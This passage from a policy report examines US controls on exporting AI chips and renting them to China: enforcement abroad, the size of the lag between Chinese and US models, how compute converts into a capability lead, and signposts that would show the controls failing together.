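A laboratory could try to spread its demand over many data centres. If it wanted 3,000 B200s, the upper end of what Will DePue's group estimated for most of the recent Chinese training runs it studied, it would need about nine sites with 333 chips each and no other Chinese customers. If it then connected the sites to train one model, they would probably count as linked, and the total would be nine times the limit. But each operator would see only its own 333 chips and might honestly not know about the rest. Training across distant sites is less efficient because the chips exchange data over slower connections.

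Smaller runs don't require splitting. The low end of the DePue group's range is 500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. A company with 333 B200s in one place could do the same work in three to four and a half months, provided it used no more than half of the data centre. The top of the range would take the same chips 18 to 27 months, by which time the model would be out of date. The limit should therefore hinder the largest Chinese training runs, but it won't stop a company willing to take longer from training a decent model.

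These estimates also make individual rentals look more important than Tan suggested in May, when he said INF Tech's 2,300 chips were orders of magnitude fewer than a company would need to train a new frontier model. That may be true of the largest American models, but by the DePue group's figures, 2,300 Blackwells would have been enough to train most of the Chinese ones.

Splitting works much better for jobs that divide naturally. A company can serve a finished model to millions of people, or run experiments, on a few hundred chips in each of twenty data centres with little loss. If total compute matters as much as Heim has argued, this leaves a sizeable gap in the rule, though a company would have to sign and hide many contracts to exploit it.

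### Enforcement abroad

The Bureau has few people to check any of this. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that enforcing the hardware rules already stretches the Bureau. Providers will have to do most of the checking, and they lose money whenever they find a violation.

The Bureau's main threat is to cut off future supplies. An operator that hopes to install Rubin chips next year has a strong reason to comply. One that has finished buying has much less reason, and its existing chips will be useful for years. Washington can put such an operator on the Entity List, but that also mostly affects new purchases.

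The Commerce Department has also warned host countries that it could restrict imports from any that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia had already started to collect some of the information that Washington wants. In the week before the rule came out, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Inspectors can use the power figure to check the declared chip imports. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so a site that declares 1,000 of them should use roughly 1.5 megawatts. If it uses 10 megawatts, inspectors should ask what other equipment is there.

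Neither figure shows who is renting the chips. Malaysia has less reason to help find out than to help stop smuggling, because Chinese tenants bring it investment and jobs, while smuggling brings it little except embarrassment. Tan expects host countries to object to the lost revenue and to American authority over buildings on their soil. He adds that the cost of the checks could push some operators towards Chinese hardware.

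### First reactions from Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule would probably slow the development of the company's next model. He said that everyone in China would have less advanced compute, "no matter when you actually started leasing", so he seems to expect the rule to affect existing contracts as well as new ones. The Japanese deal, for example, covers 15,000 B200s, which total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit, and the rule applies in Japan as it does everywhere else outside the United States.

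On the same call, Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, said that the rule wouldn't seriously hurt its cloud revenue. The cloud business mostly runs finished models for customers, and Tencent's newer models need only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips to run, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Mitchell's statement is compatible with Lau's, since Nvidia's advantage is much larger in training models than in running them. Lau's admission is more credible, though, because executives like to reassure investors.

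Alibaba said, more vaguely, that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. These first reactions suggest that the rule will have a real effect, at least on training, although Chinese companies also have an interest in persuading Washington's trading partners that it does harm. Better evidence will come after 17 February, when it should be clearer how many operators applied for licences, how many the Bureau granted, and whether any Chinese customers had to leave.

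### Data centres that run on Chinese chips

All of this oversight depends on the operator needing American chips. A data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips does not have to give the Bureau any records and has no future American shipments to lose. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that using Ascend chips could break US rules, because the chips were probably made with American technology. That might deter a Malaysian operator that also wants to buy from Nvidia, but it is unlikely to deter a Chinese one.

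For now, the shortage of Chinese chips protects the rule. Chinese companies would need nearly 2 million Ascend 950s, each about half as powerful as an H100, to replace the almost 1 million H100 equivalents they rent. That is more than a year and a half of Huawei's likely output at the 2026 rate, and Huawei's customers already want more than it can make. A laboratory that loses its rented Blackwells in February will probably have to wait, buy smuggled chips or train a smaller model. The same shortage makes it hard for Malaysian or Indonesian operators to switch to Huawei, even if they dislike the American paperwork.

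The protection will weaken unevenly. Inference will probably move first, and Tencent says its own already has. Training will probably follow if Huawei delivers the Ascend 950DT in the numbers it has promised for 2027. When a workload moves to a Chinese data centre, a provider outside China also loses whatever ability it had to monitor that workload. Lau expects the rule to speed up the move by making Chinese companies rely on domestic chips. He is probably right that they will want to switch, but the pace depends mostly on Huawei's memory supply, which the rule doesn't change.

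Tan, who wrote before the rule, thought the United States could use cloud restrictions only once, and that using them too early would give up leverage for a small gain. The argument has merit, because a threat to cut off rented chips would have been worth most in a crisis. But the threat loses value each year as Chinese chips improve, so waiting would also have given up leverage. Case-by-case licensing keeps some of the leverage, since the Bureau can approve a few large rentals and later refuse to renew them.

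Alibaba may provide the first test outside China. It plans to build data centres abroad, and in September its chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. If Alibaba fills its foreign sites with Nvidia chips, it will need American licences and will have to account for its customers. If it can use its own chips instead, a Malaysian or Brazilian company will be able to rent a large amount of compute, and only Alibaba will know what the customer uses it for.

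## Whether more chips mean a lasting lead in AI capability

Export licences, location checks and limits on renting can keep chips away from Chinese laboratories. These controls keep Chinese AI behind American AI only if more compute gives a lead in capability (the conversion condition). Aqib Zakaria roughly estimates that the United States has about 15 times as much compute as China. Yet on most measures the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind the best American ones.

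### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests of AI models, to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored that low. In its latest comparison, which covers models up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months since 2023. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4, and has been as short as four months.

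Epoch AI's newer figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. That estimate is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the benchmark results. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months.

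Government testers have found longer lags than Chinese developers claim. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro solved 74 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 79. PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another language, is private, so developers can't tune a model to it. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on that test, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

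*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch's four months by that factor gives a figure close to CAISI's eight. The post adds that people often run private tests on Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly and make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

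GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in June 2026, did better. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, overall, and it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a four-month lag on 70 short cyber tasks, but a lag of nearly seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives an overall range of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute cautions that its results apply only to cyber tasks. They also don't show whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six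 to seven months behind on cyber, so the lag may have stopped shrinking.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, persuaded some people that China had almost caught up with the US. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was more cautious in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, estimating that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

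The British and American testing institutes found a much larger difference in cyber skills in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most capable American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack on average, while Kimi K3 completed 17. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of them into attacks that let the attacker run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did this with none. The institutes didn't convert these results into months, and they tested K3 on fewer tasks than other models.

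This difference meets Bauschard's test for a lead because it changes what one side can do to the other, but the difference may not have lasted long. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox security fixes to build working one-click attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The two tests involve different browsers, so they aren't strictly comparable.

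A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in scores. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), but such percentages shrink on tests where every good model gets a nearly perfect score. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored about 98 per cent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

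### What a compute advantage is worth in months

A simple model connects the lead in chips to the lead in time. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on the compute used to train it, and that American and Chinese laboratories both multiply that compute by g every year. If American laboratories use r times as much, Chinese ones reach today's American level after t years, when gᵗ = r. Taking logarithms gives

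t = ln(r) / ln(g)

If g is 5, which is close to the usual estimates for recent years, a tenfold advantage equals a lead of 2.30 / 1.61 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Conversely, a lag of four months, or a third of a year, corresponds to a ratio of 5^(1/3) ≈ 1.7.

Better algorithms shorten the lead. If they let laboratories get three times as much out of the same compute each year, and both sides have them, the effective growth rate is 5 × 3 = 15. A tenfold advantage is then worth only about 10 months, and a four-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about 2.5. (The earlier estimate that a tenfold gap could last more than three years assumed slower progress in algorithms and no growth in Chinese compute.)

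The table shows the compute ratio that each measured lag would imply.

| Measurement | Lag in months | Ratio if g = 5 | Ratio if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: open against closed models, 2026 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI: Chinese against US models since 2023 | 7 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

All of these ratios are well below 15. The formula is missing something, and the national totals are also the wrong figures to put into it.

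The formula uses the compute that went into each side's best model, which is hard to estimate from a country's total. American companies divide their chips among several competing laboratories and hundreds of millions of users. A Chinese laboratory with far fewer chips can put a larger share of them into one training run.

Actual training runs don't fit the formula well either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored less than 2 points below GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute required would have fallen by a factor of only 1.7 in the almost six months between the releases, so Moonshot did nearly as well with about a seventh of what the formula predicts. Epoch calls its GPT-5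 estimate speculative, but an error would have to be about sevenfold to explain the gap.

More compute doesn't reliably mean a better model among American companies either. By Epoch's figures, xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower. Data, training methods and researchers' skill also matter, and the formula assumes they are equal on both sides.

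The formula's growth rates are uncertain too. If the controls held Chinese compute growth to threefold a year while American compute kept growing fivefold, a Chinese laboratory that started with a tenth of the compute would need 25 months to reach today's American level, and the lag would lengthen every year. If growth slowed to twofold on both sides, the same tenfold advantage would become a 40-month lead, but only because both sides had slowed down, and American models would be no further ahead in ability.

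### How laboratories catch up without more chips

The company that goes first has to find out what works, and its rivals can learn much of this without repeating the work. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o1-mini on Epoch's index. DeepSeek also published an account of how it had trained R1. A laboratory that already knows an approach works can avoid using compute on approaches that don't.

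Chinese laboratories also learn from each other because they publish their models' weights. In its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. If one of them finds a good method, the others can study the resulting model within days.

A more contentious way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves compute because the model can learn from successful answers without first making the many failed attempts that learning a hard task by trial and error requires. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using large numbers of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers for this purpose. Anthropic sells Claude and supports tighter controls, so it has reasons to emphasise copying,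 and outsiders can't tell how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may account for Kimi K3's uneven results. The public versions of American models block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a developer who copied their answers could end up with few examples of that skill. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 is evidence against this as a general rule, because CAISI found it closer to the American frontier on cyber tasks than overall.

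Distillation can help a lagging developer catch up but is unlikely to put it ahead, because the stronger model has to exist first and the developer has to be able to query it. American companies can make copying harder by watching for suspicious accounts or by keeping their best models to themselves. These measures don't depend on chips, and supporters of the controls who worry about a shrinking lead should probably give them more attention.

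A short lag also takes few chips to close. If a four-month lag corresponds to a ratio of 1.7, Moonshot would have needed 3,400 to 5,100 Blackwell chips to remove it, instead of the 2,000 to 3,000 that Will DePue's group estimated for Kimi K3. Even an eight-month lag, with a ratio of 6.1, would take only 12,000 to 18,000. On Epoch's median estimate, smugglers have brought the equivalent of more than ten times that many into China. One determined company could therefore probably close such a gap, although American laboratories could respond by training larger models.

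### What the extra chips are used for

At any given moment, most of a large laboratory's chips are serving users, running AI agents and testing ideas for the next model, rather than training its best model. Lennart Heim's argument about total compute is based on these uses. Benchmarks compare single copies of models, so they mostly don't show an advantage in these uses.

If agents on both sides needed the same amount of compute, a country with 15 times as much could run 15 times as many. Extra compute can also make up for a weaker model. In the simulated network attack, the best American model succeeded seven times in ten and Kimi K3 one time in ten. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, two attempts with the American model would succeed at least once 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3²). Kimi K3 would need 23 attempts to match that (1 − 0.9²³ ≈ 0.91). China could make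 up for its weaker models by running them more, but it has less compute with which to do so.

Chinese models might need less compute per task than American ones, but their price advantage over an American model of similar ability is modest, nowhere near enough to offset a fifteenfold gap in chips. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The results ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. AISI's simulated network attack showed a much larger difference at list prices, costing about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. That comparison is less fair because V4 Pro got less far in the attack than the Claude models, and list prices include profit margins and perhaps subsidies.

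Publishing a model's weights gets around part of the shortage, because foreign customers can run the model on chips they own or rent. A bank in Frankfurt that runs Kimi K3 on rented Nvidia hardware uses none of China's compute. This helps Chinese companies win users abroad, but it doesn't give Chinese factories, ministries or laboratories any more AI agents.

More chips also let a laboratory run more experiments, a less visible advantage. Laboratories usually try a new method in many small training runs before a large one, so one with ten times the chips can test far more ideas. Since the recent Chinese training runs needed so few chips, the shortage probably hurts Chinese researchers mainly by limiting how many ideas they can test.

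The advantage could grow if AI agents come to do much of the research, which is how Amodei argues a temporary lead could become durable. Suppose American laboratories, with more agents, improved their algorithms fourfold a year while Chinese ones managed threefold. An effective tenfold advantage would grow to about 18-fold in two years, and the Chinese lag would lengthen from 10 months to about 13, a fairly small change. A much larger difference in the pace of research would matter more, but only if American laboratories could keep their discoveries secret, since a method that leaks within a few months speeds up both sides.

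Epoch warns that its estimate probably understates the American lead because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. A company that uses such a model only for its own research benefits from it without giving rivals anything to copy. The gap between released models could then stay at four to eight months while the real gap widened, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

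### Why the gap is small

China's lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about half that by 2026, although Washington banned more chips in the meantime. This is good evidence against the claim that a chip shortage would stop Chinese laboratories from building models near the frontier. It doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them. China has plenty of engineers and money, and with unlimited Nvidia chips its best laboratories might have drawn level. Part of the fall also has nothing to do with chips, since Chinese companies started late on large language models and would have caught up somewhat anyway.

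Supporters of the controls can reply by pointing to the traces of Blackwell chips that DePue's group found in six recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3. If the laboratories that came closest to the frontier did so on chips they weren't supposed to buy, the small gap reflects smuggling or lawful renting abroad, and better enforcement should widen it. Comparing the laboratories supports this only partly. The newest Zhipu model that the group could read was trained on the older Hopper chips, yet CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2 on the cyber tests, scoring 32 per cent against 24 on the V8 flaws, but it was also a month newer. With so few models, researchers can't separate the effect of the chips from the skill of the laboratory. The Hopper chips may also have been bought unlawfully.

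The other defence of the controls is that they haven't had their full effect yet. Chinese companies stocked up on Hopper chips made for their market while those were legal, and the gap between American and Chinese chips is still widening. But supporters can repeat this argument every year, so it can't be tested unless they say when the full effect should appear. Amodei forecast that AI needing millions of chips would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Moonshot apparently got close to the public frontier with a few thousand.

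The formula suggests a lasting lead. If Chinese laboratories have to multiply their training compute by five each year to keep their present distance, a run like Kimi K3's would take 10,000 to 15,000 Blackwells in mid-2027. That equals 25,000 to 37,500 H100s, less than half of what DeepSeek plans to install at its new site in Inner Mongolia. By mid-2028 it would take the equivalent of 125,000 to 187,500 H100s, and the top of that range is more than twice what the site will hold. One or two laboratories could probably still find that many chips, especially with Beijing's help. Six laboratories would together need up to 1.1 million H100 equivalents, more than half of all the domestic and rented compute that Zakaria thinks China has now.

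## How the instruments would fail together, and what would show it

Export controls, limits on chipmaking tools, cloud oversight and racing could all fail together, because all four depend on China being short of good AI chips. A government that adopts all four therefore can't count on the rest to keep working if one fails. Engineers call the loss of several safeguards to a single cause a common-cause failure. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had emergency diesel generators, but the 2011 tsunami flooded nearly all of them because most were in basements.

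### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much a shared premise matters. Suppose the premise of sustained US control has a 30 per cent chance of failing. Each of the four instruments works with probability 0.8 if the premise holds and 0.2 if it fails. Any one instrument then fails with probability

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38

A planner who assumed that the four failed independently would put the chance of losing all of them at 0.38⁴, or about 2 per cent. But they tend to fail in the same circumstances, so the correct figure is

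0.7 × 0.2⁴ + 0.3 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.12

or about 12 per cent, six times as high. Nearly all of it comes from cases in which the premise fails. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | One instrument fails | All four fail, if independent | All four fail, sharing the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Premise fails with probability 0.1 | 26% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Premise fails with probability 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 20.6% |
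| Instruments work with probability 0.95 if the premise holds | 27.5% | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Instruments work with probability 0.5 if the premise fails | 29% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The chance of losing all four instruments depends mainly on how likely the premise is to fail and how well the instruments work afterwards. Making each instrument much more reliable while the premise holds hardly changes that chance. Adding more instruments of the same kind doesn't help much either. A fifth with the original probabilities would cut the risk from 12.4 to 9.9 per cent, while one unrelated to chips that worked only half the time would cut it to 6.2 per cent.

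The failure of one instrument is also evidence that the others may fail. In this example, the first failure raises the probability that the premise has failed from 30 to 63 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.38), and a second raises it to 87 per cent. If cloud oversight collapsed, Washington would therefore need to find out why before assuming that only the cloud rules were at fault.

The real instruments are less alike than these. Racing could outlast the others if American companies kept outspending Chinese ones, so 12 per cent may be too high even on these inputs. The premise can also fail if any one of its five conditions fails, and some of those failures are much easier to repair than others.

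### If China makes enough chips

In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Washington policy institute CSIS says the controls can succeed only if Washington prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from creating a viable Chinese alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. CSIS thinks the controls can at best slow both.

If Huawei and SMIC succeeded before 2030, it would probably be through better memory rather than better lithography, because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM) most. In this scenario, the Chinese memory maker CXMT solves its production problems early, and by 2029 a Chinese laboratory can order as many decent accelerators as it can pay for.

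The main effect of export controls would then be that Nvidia lost customers. Limits on chipmaking tools would still keep each Chinese chip well behind Nvidia's best, but Dutch ministers would find it harder to justify ASML's lost sales once China had plenty of accelerators. Cloud customers could move to data centres with Chinese chips, out of the Bureau's reach. American companies could keep racing, but one that gave up part of its lead to work on safety would have no dependable way to regain it.

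Cloud oversight would probably fail first, as inference moved to Chinese chips before training did. Because the failures would be staggered, officials might see several seemingly unrelated problems over two or three years rather than one.

Stricter enforcement couldn't reverse this. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies. If Washington enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200s, the American advantage in 2027 rises from 6 times to 12 times. With the same enforcement, the advantage in 2030 is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a 17-fold advantage is a lead of about 13 months and a fivefold one about 7.

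A fivefold advantage is still large, so whether the supply condition would have failed depends on what counts as "enough" chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China only has to concentrate enough compute for one laboratory to match the leading American training runs, which it put at about 100,000 chips. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would have the arithmetic capacity of about 80,000 H100s. The CSIS test suits a race for the best model, but it doesn't address Lennart Heim's point about total compute.

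### If controlled chips leak at scale

Suppose that Chinese chips stay scarce but smugglers and foreign data centres give Chinese laboratories all the Nvidia chips they can afford. Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast a milder version of this. According to ServerNews, a Russian trade site, the institute expected China's compute to grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents in October 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips. The rented part would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million.

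If large numbers of foreign chips leaked into China, export controls on chips and cloud oversight would stop working, and the American lead in AI would shrink. Limits on chipmaking tools would survive, but they would matter less while foreign chips were plentiful. They would matter a great deal once Washington closed the leak, because China would have no domestic replacement ready.

Washington can repair a leak in its chip controls because smuggling is useful only if it continues. Chips go out of date and laboratories need several times more compute every year, so smugglers would have to bring in each new generation. But a factory that has learned to make good accelerators keeps producing them whatever Washington does.

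ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the November rule actually stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, a six-month delay would require stopping more than half of that rented compute. The model does not estimate the delay in capability, which would probably be shorter because Chinese laboratories also advance by copying.

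The repair also depends on Washington's resolve. The rule exempts chips used only for recommender systems, and DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, so a generous reading of the exemption could undo much of the rule. Licences could also reopen the route. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have added about as much compute as China rents in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. Rhodium Group expects a muddle between full enforcement and open trade.

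### When signposts point opposite ways

Heavy smuggling is evidence against the tracking condition, but it also suggests that the supply condition holds, because few companies would pay a premium for smuggled Nvidia chips if Huawei could sell them something as good. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues more generally that Chinese companies are keeping up but couldn't do so without American help.

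A fall in smuggling is harder to interpret. Enforcement may have improved, or Chinese chips may have become good enough that nobody needs to smuggle. Companies might also be renting more chips, or Beijing might have let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. A rise is ambiguous too. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase from 2024 to 2025 to tighter controls, which gave buyers a stronger reason to smuggle.

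Reading smuggling together with Chinese output narrows the possibilities:

| | Chinese output stays low | Chinese output rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Smuggling stays high** | Supply holds and tracking is failing | Demand exceeds both sources, or smuggled parts are going into Chinese chips |
| **Smuggling falls** | Enforcement is probably working | Chinese chips may be replacing foreign ones |

Prices help most in telling these apart. The price of smuggled chips in China should rise if enforcement reduces their number and fall if buyers are switching to Huawei. In late October an eight-chip H200 server cost three times as much as a year earlier, and Huawei had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent. Both kinds of chip were therefore scarce, which suggests the supply condition still held.

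If enforcement is working, new models from China's smaller laboratories should be delayed first. The Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (December 2026) predicts that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai will suffer more than Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. If the smaller laboratories keep releasing good models on time, and Will DePue's test finds no trace of Nvidia chips in the weights, they are probably using Chinese chips.

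Purchasing records are also useful, because Chinese buyers write them for their own purposes. C4ADS found restricted American hardware in procurement documents from Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. If buyers keep issuing tenders for Nvidia chips and the tenders go unfilled, that would suggest the controls are being enforced. A switch to Ascend would not necessarily mean that Chinese chips had improved, because Beijing has told new data centres that received state money to use only domestic chips, according to Reuters sources cited by Heffernan in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Private companies' choices would be better evidence of quality.

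Huawei's output is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that many of its chips contain foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, somewhat more than IDC's count for the first half of the year suggests. Its breakdown by memory is:

- 750,000 with slower memory that Chinese companies could supply
- 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM
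- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 newer chips with smuggled HBM

About a third of Huawei's accelerators depend on foreign HBM, so a rise in Huawei's shipments could reflect a failure of tracking rather than of supply. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei ships more chips with fast memory in 2027, and teardowns find Chinese HBM inside, the supply condition is weakening.

UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Market share is a poor indicator, though, because it doesn't show how many chips those companies make.

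### Signposts and trigger levels

The trigger levels in this table are suggestions. Where a forecast exists, they are beyond the forecast value, so that ordinary data errors are less likely to set them off. "Instruments affected" lists the instruments that depend on the condition.

| Observation | Condition tested | Instruments affected | Latest reading | Level that should prompt a change of plan | Reliability of the data |
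|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's yearly compute output as a share of Nvidia's | Supply | All four | Under 4% in 2026 | 10% in any year up to 2028 | Fair: independent estimates, but Huawei discloses little |
| Chinese HBM production | Supply | All four | A fifth of CXMT's HBM3 usable | 100,000 wafers a month, half usable, by the end of 2027 | Poor: largely anonymous reports |
| Chinese immersion DUV machines in regular production | Supply | All four, starting with tool limits | About 5 planned for 2026 | 45 delivered in a year, or one order from TSMC or Samsung | Poor: a few anonymous sources |
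| Dutch and Japanese limits on tools | Alliance | Tool limits | In force; no EUV sales to China | An EUV licence, or an end to limits on newer DUV machines | Good: the rules are public |
| Smuggled share of China's compute | Tracking | Export controls, cloud oversight | A fifth to a third | Half, in two estimates by the same method | Poor: nobody knows the detection rate |
| Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad | Tracking | Export controls, cloud oversight | 1 to 1.2 million H100 equivalents | 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | Poor: estimates differ more than tenfold |
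| Lag of the best Chinese models | Conversion | Export controls, racing | 4 to 8 months | Under 3 months for a year, on private tests | Good for released models only |
| US licences for Blackwell or Rubin chips | Resolve | Export controls, tool limits, cloud oversight | None for China | Any large sale to China | Good on rules, fair on individual licences |

The 10 per cent level for Huawei is about twice the top of Epoch's error range through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Reaching it would mean that Epoch had misjudged Chinese memory production or that a lot of foreign memory was entering China. The HBM level brings forward a SemiAnalysis forecast that Epoch uses in its model. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports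 that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, and that CXMT is reportedly running early test production of HBM3E, a newer generation than HBM3.

If Chinese companies rent at least as much compute as the Institute for Progress forecast before the November rule, the rule has failed.

Estimates of how much compute China rents are comparable only if they use the same method. ChinaTalk put the rented share of China's compute at more than a third in April 2026. It gave two-fifths in mid-November and about a fifth a week later, after building a new model. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. Watching particular data centres may work better than estimating the total. Epoch follows a number of foreign data centres that appear to have Chinese tenants, and three of them, all in Johor, hold about 94 per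 cent of the group's compute. If their electricity use hasn't changed by the summer of 2027 and the Bureau has issued few licences, the rule probably isn't working.

The model lag can also shrink without any change in chips. CNAS (2026) warns that gains from distillation spread quickly, because other Chinese companies can distil from the first one that does it. The investment commentary *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half. A shorter lag would therefore be a reason to check how well American companies protect their models before concluding that the chip controls had failed.

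Huawei's recent roadmap change shows why trigger levels should be based on production rather than announcements. According to an Institute for Progress analysis of the H200 decision, Huawei didn't plan to match that chip until the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. The Ascend 960DT, which has about the same TPP, is now due in the first quarter, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that supply still can't keep up.

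The other surprise was in lithography. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese immersion DUV machines to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later The Information reported that the first five would arrive that year, and ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent in a day, as *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) recounts. Five machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast may still be right.

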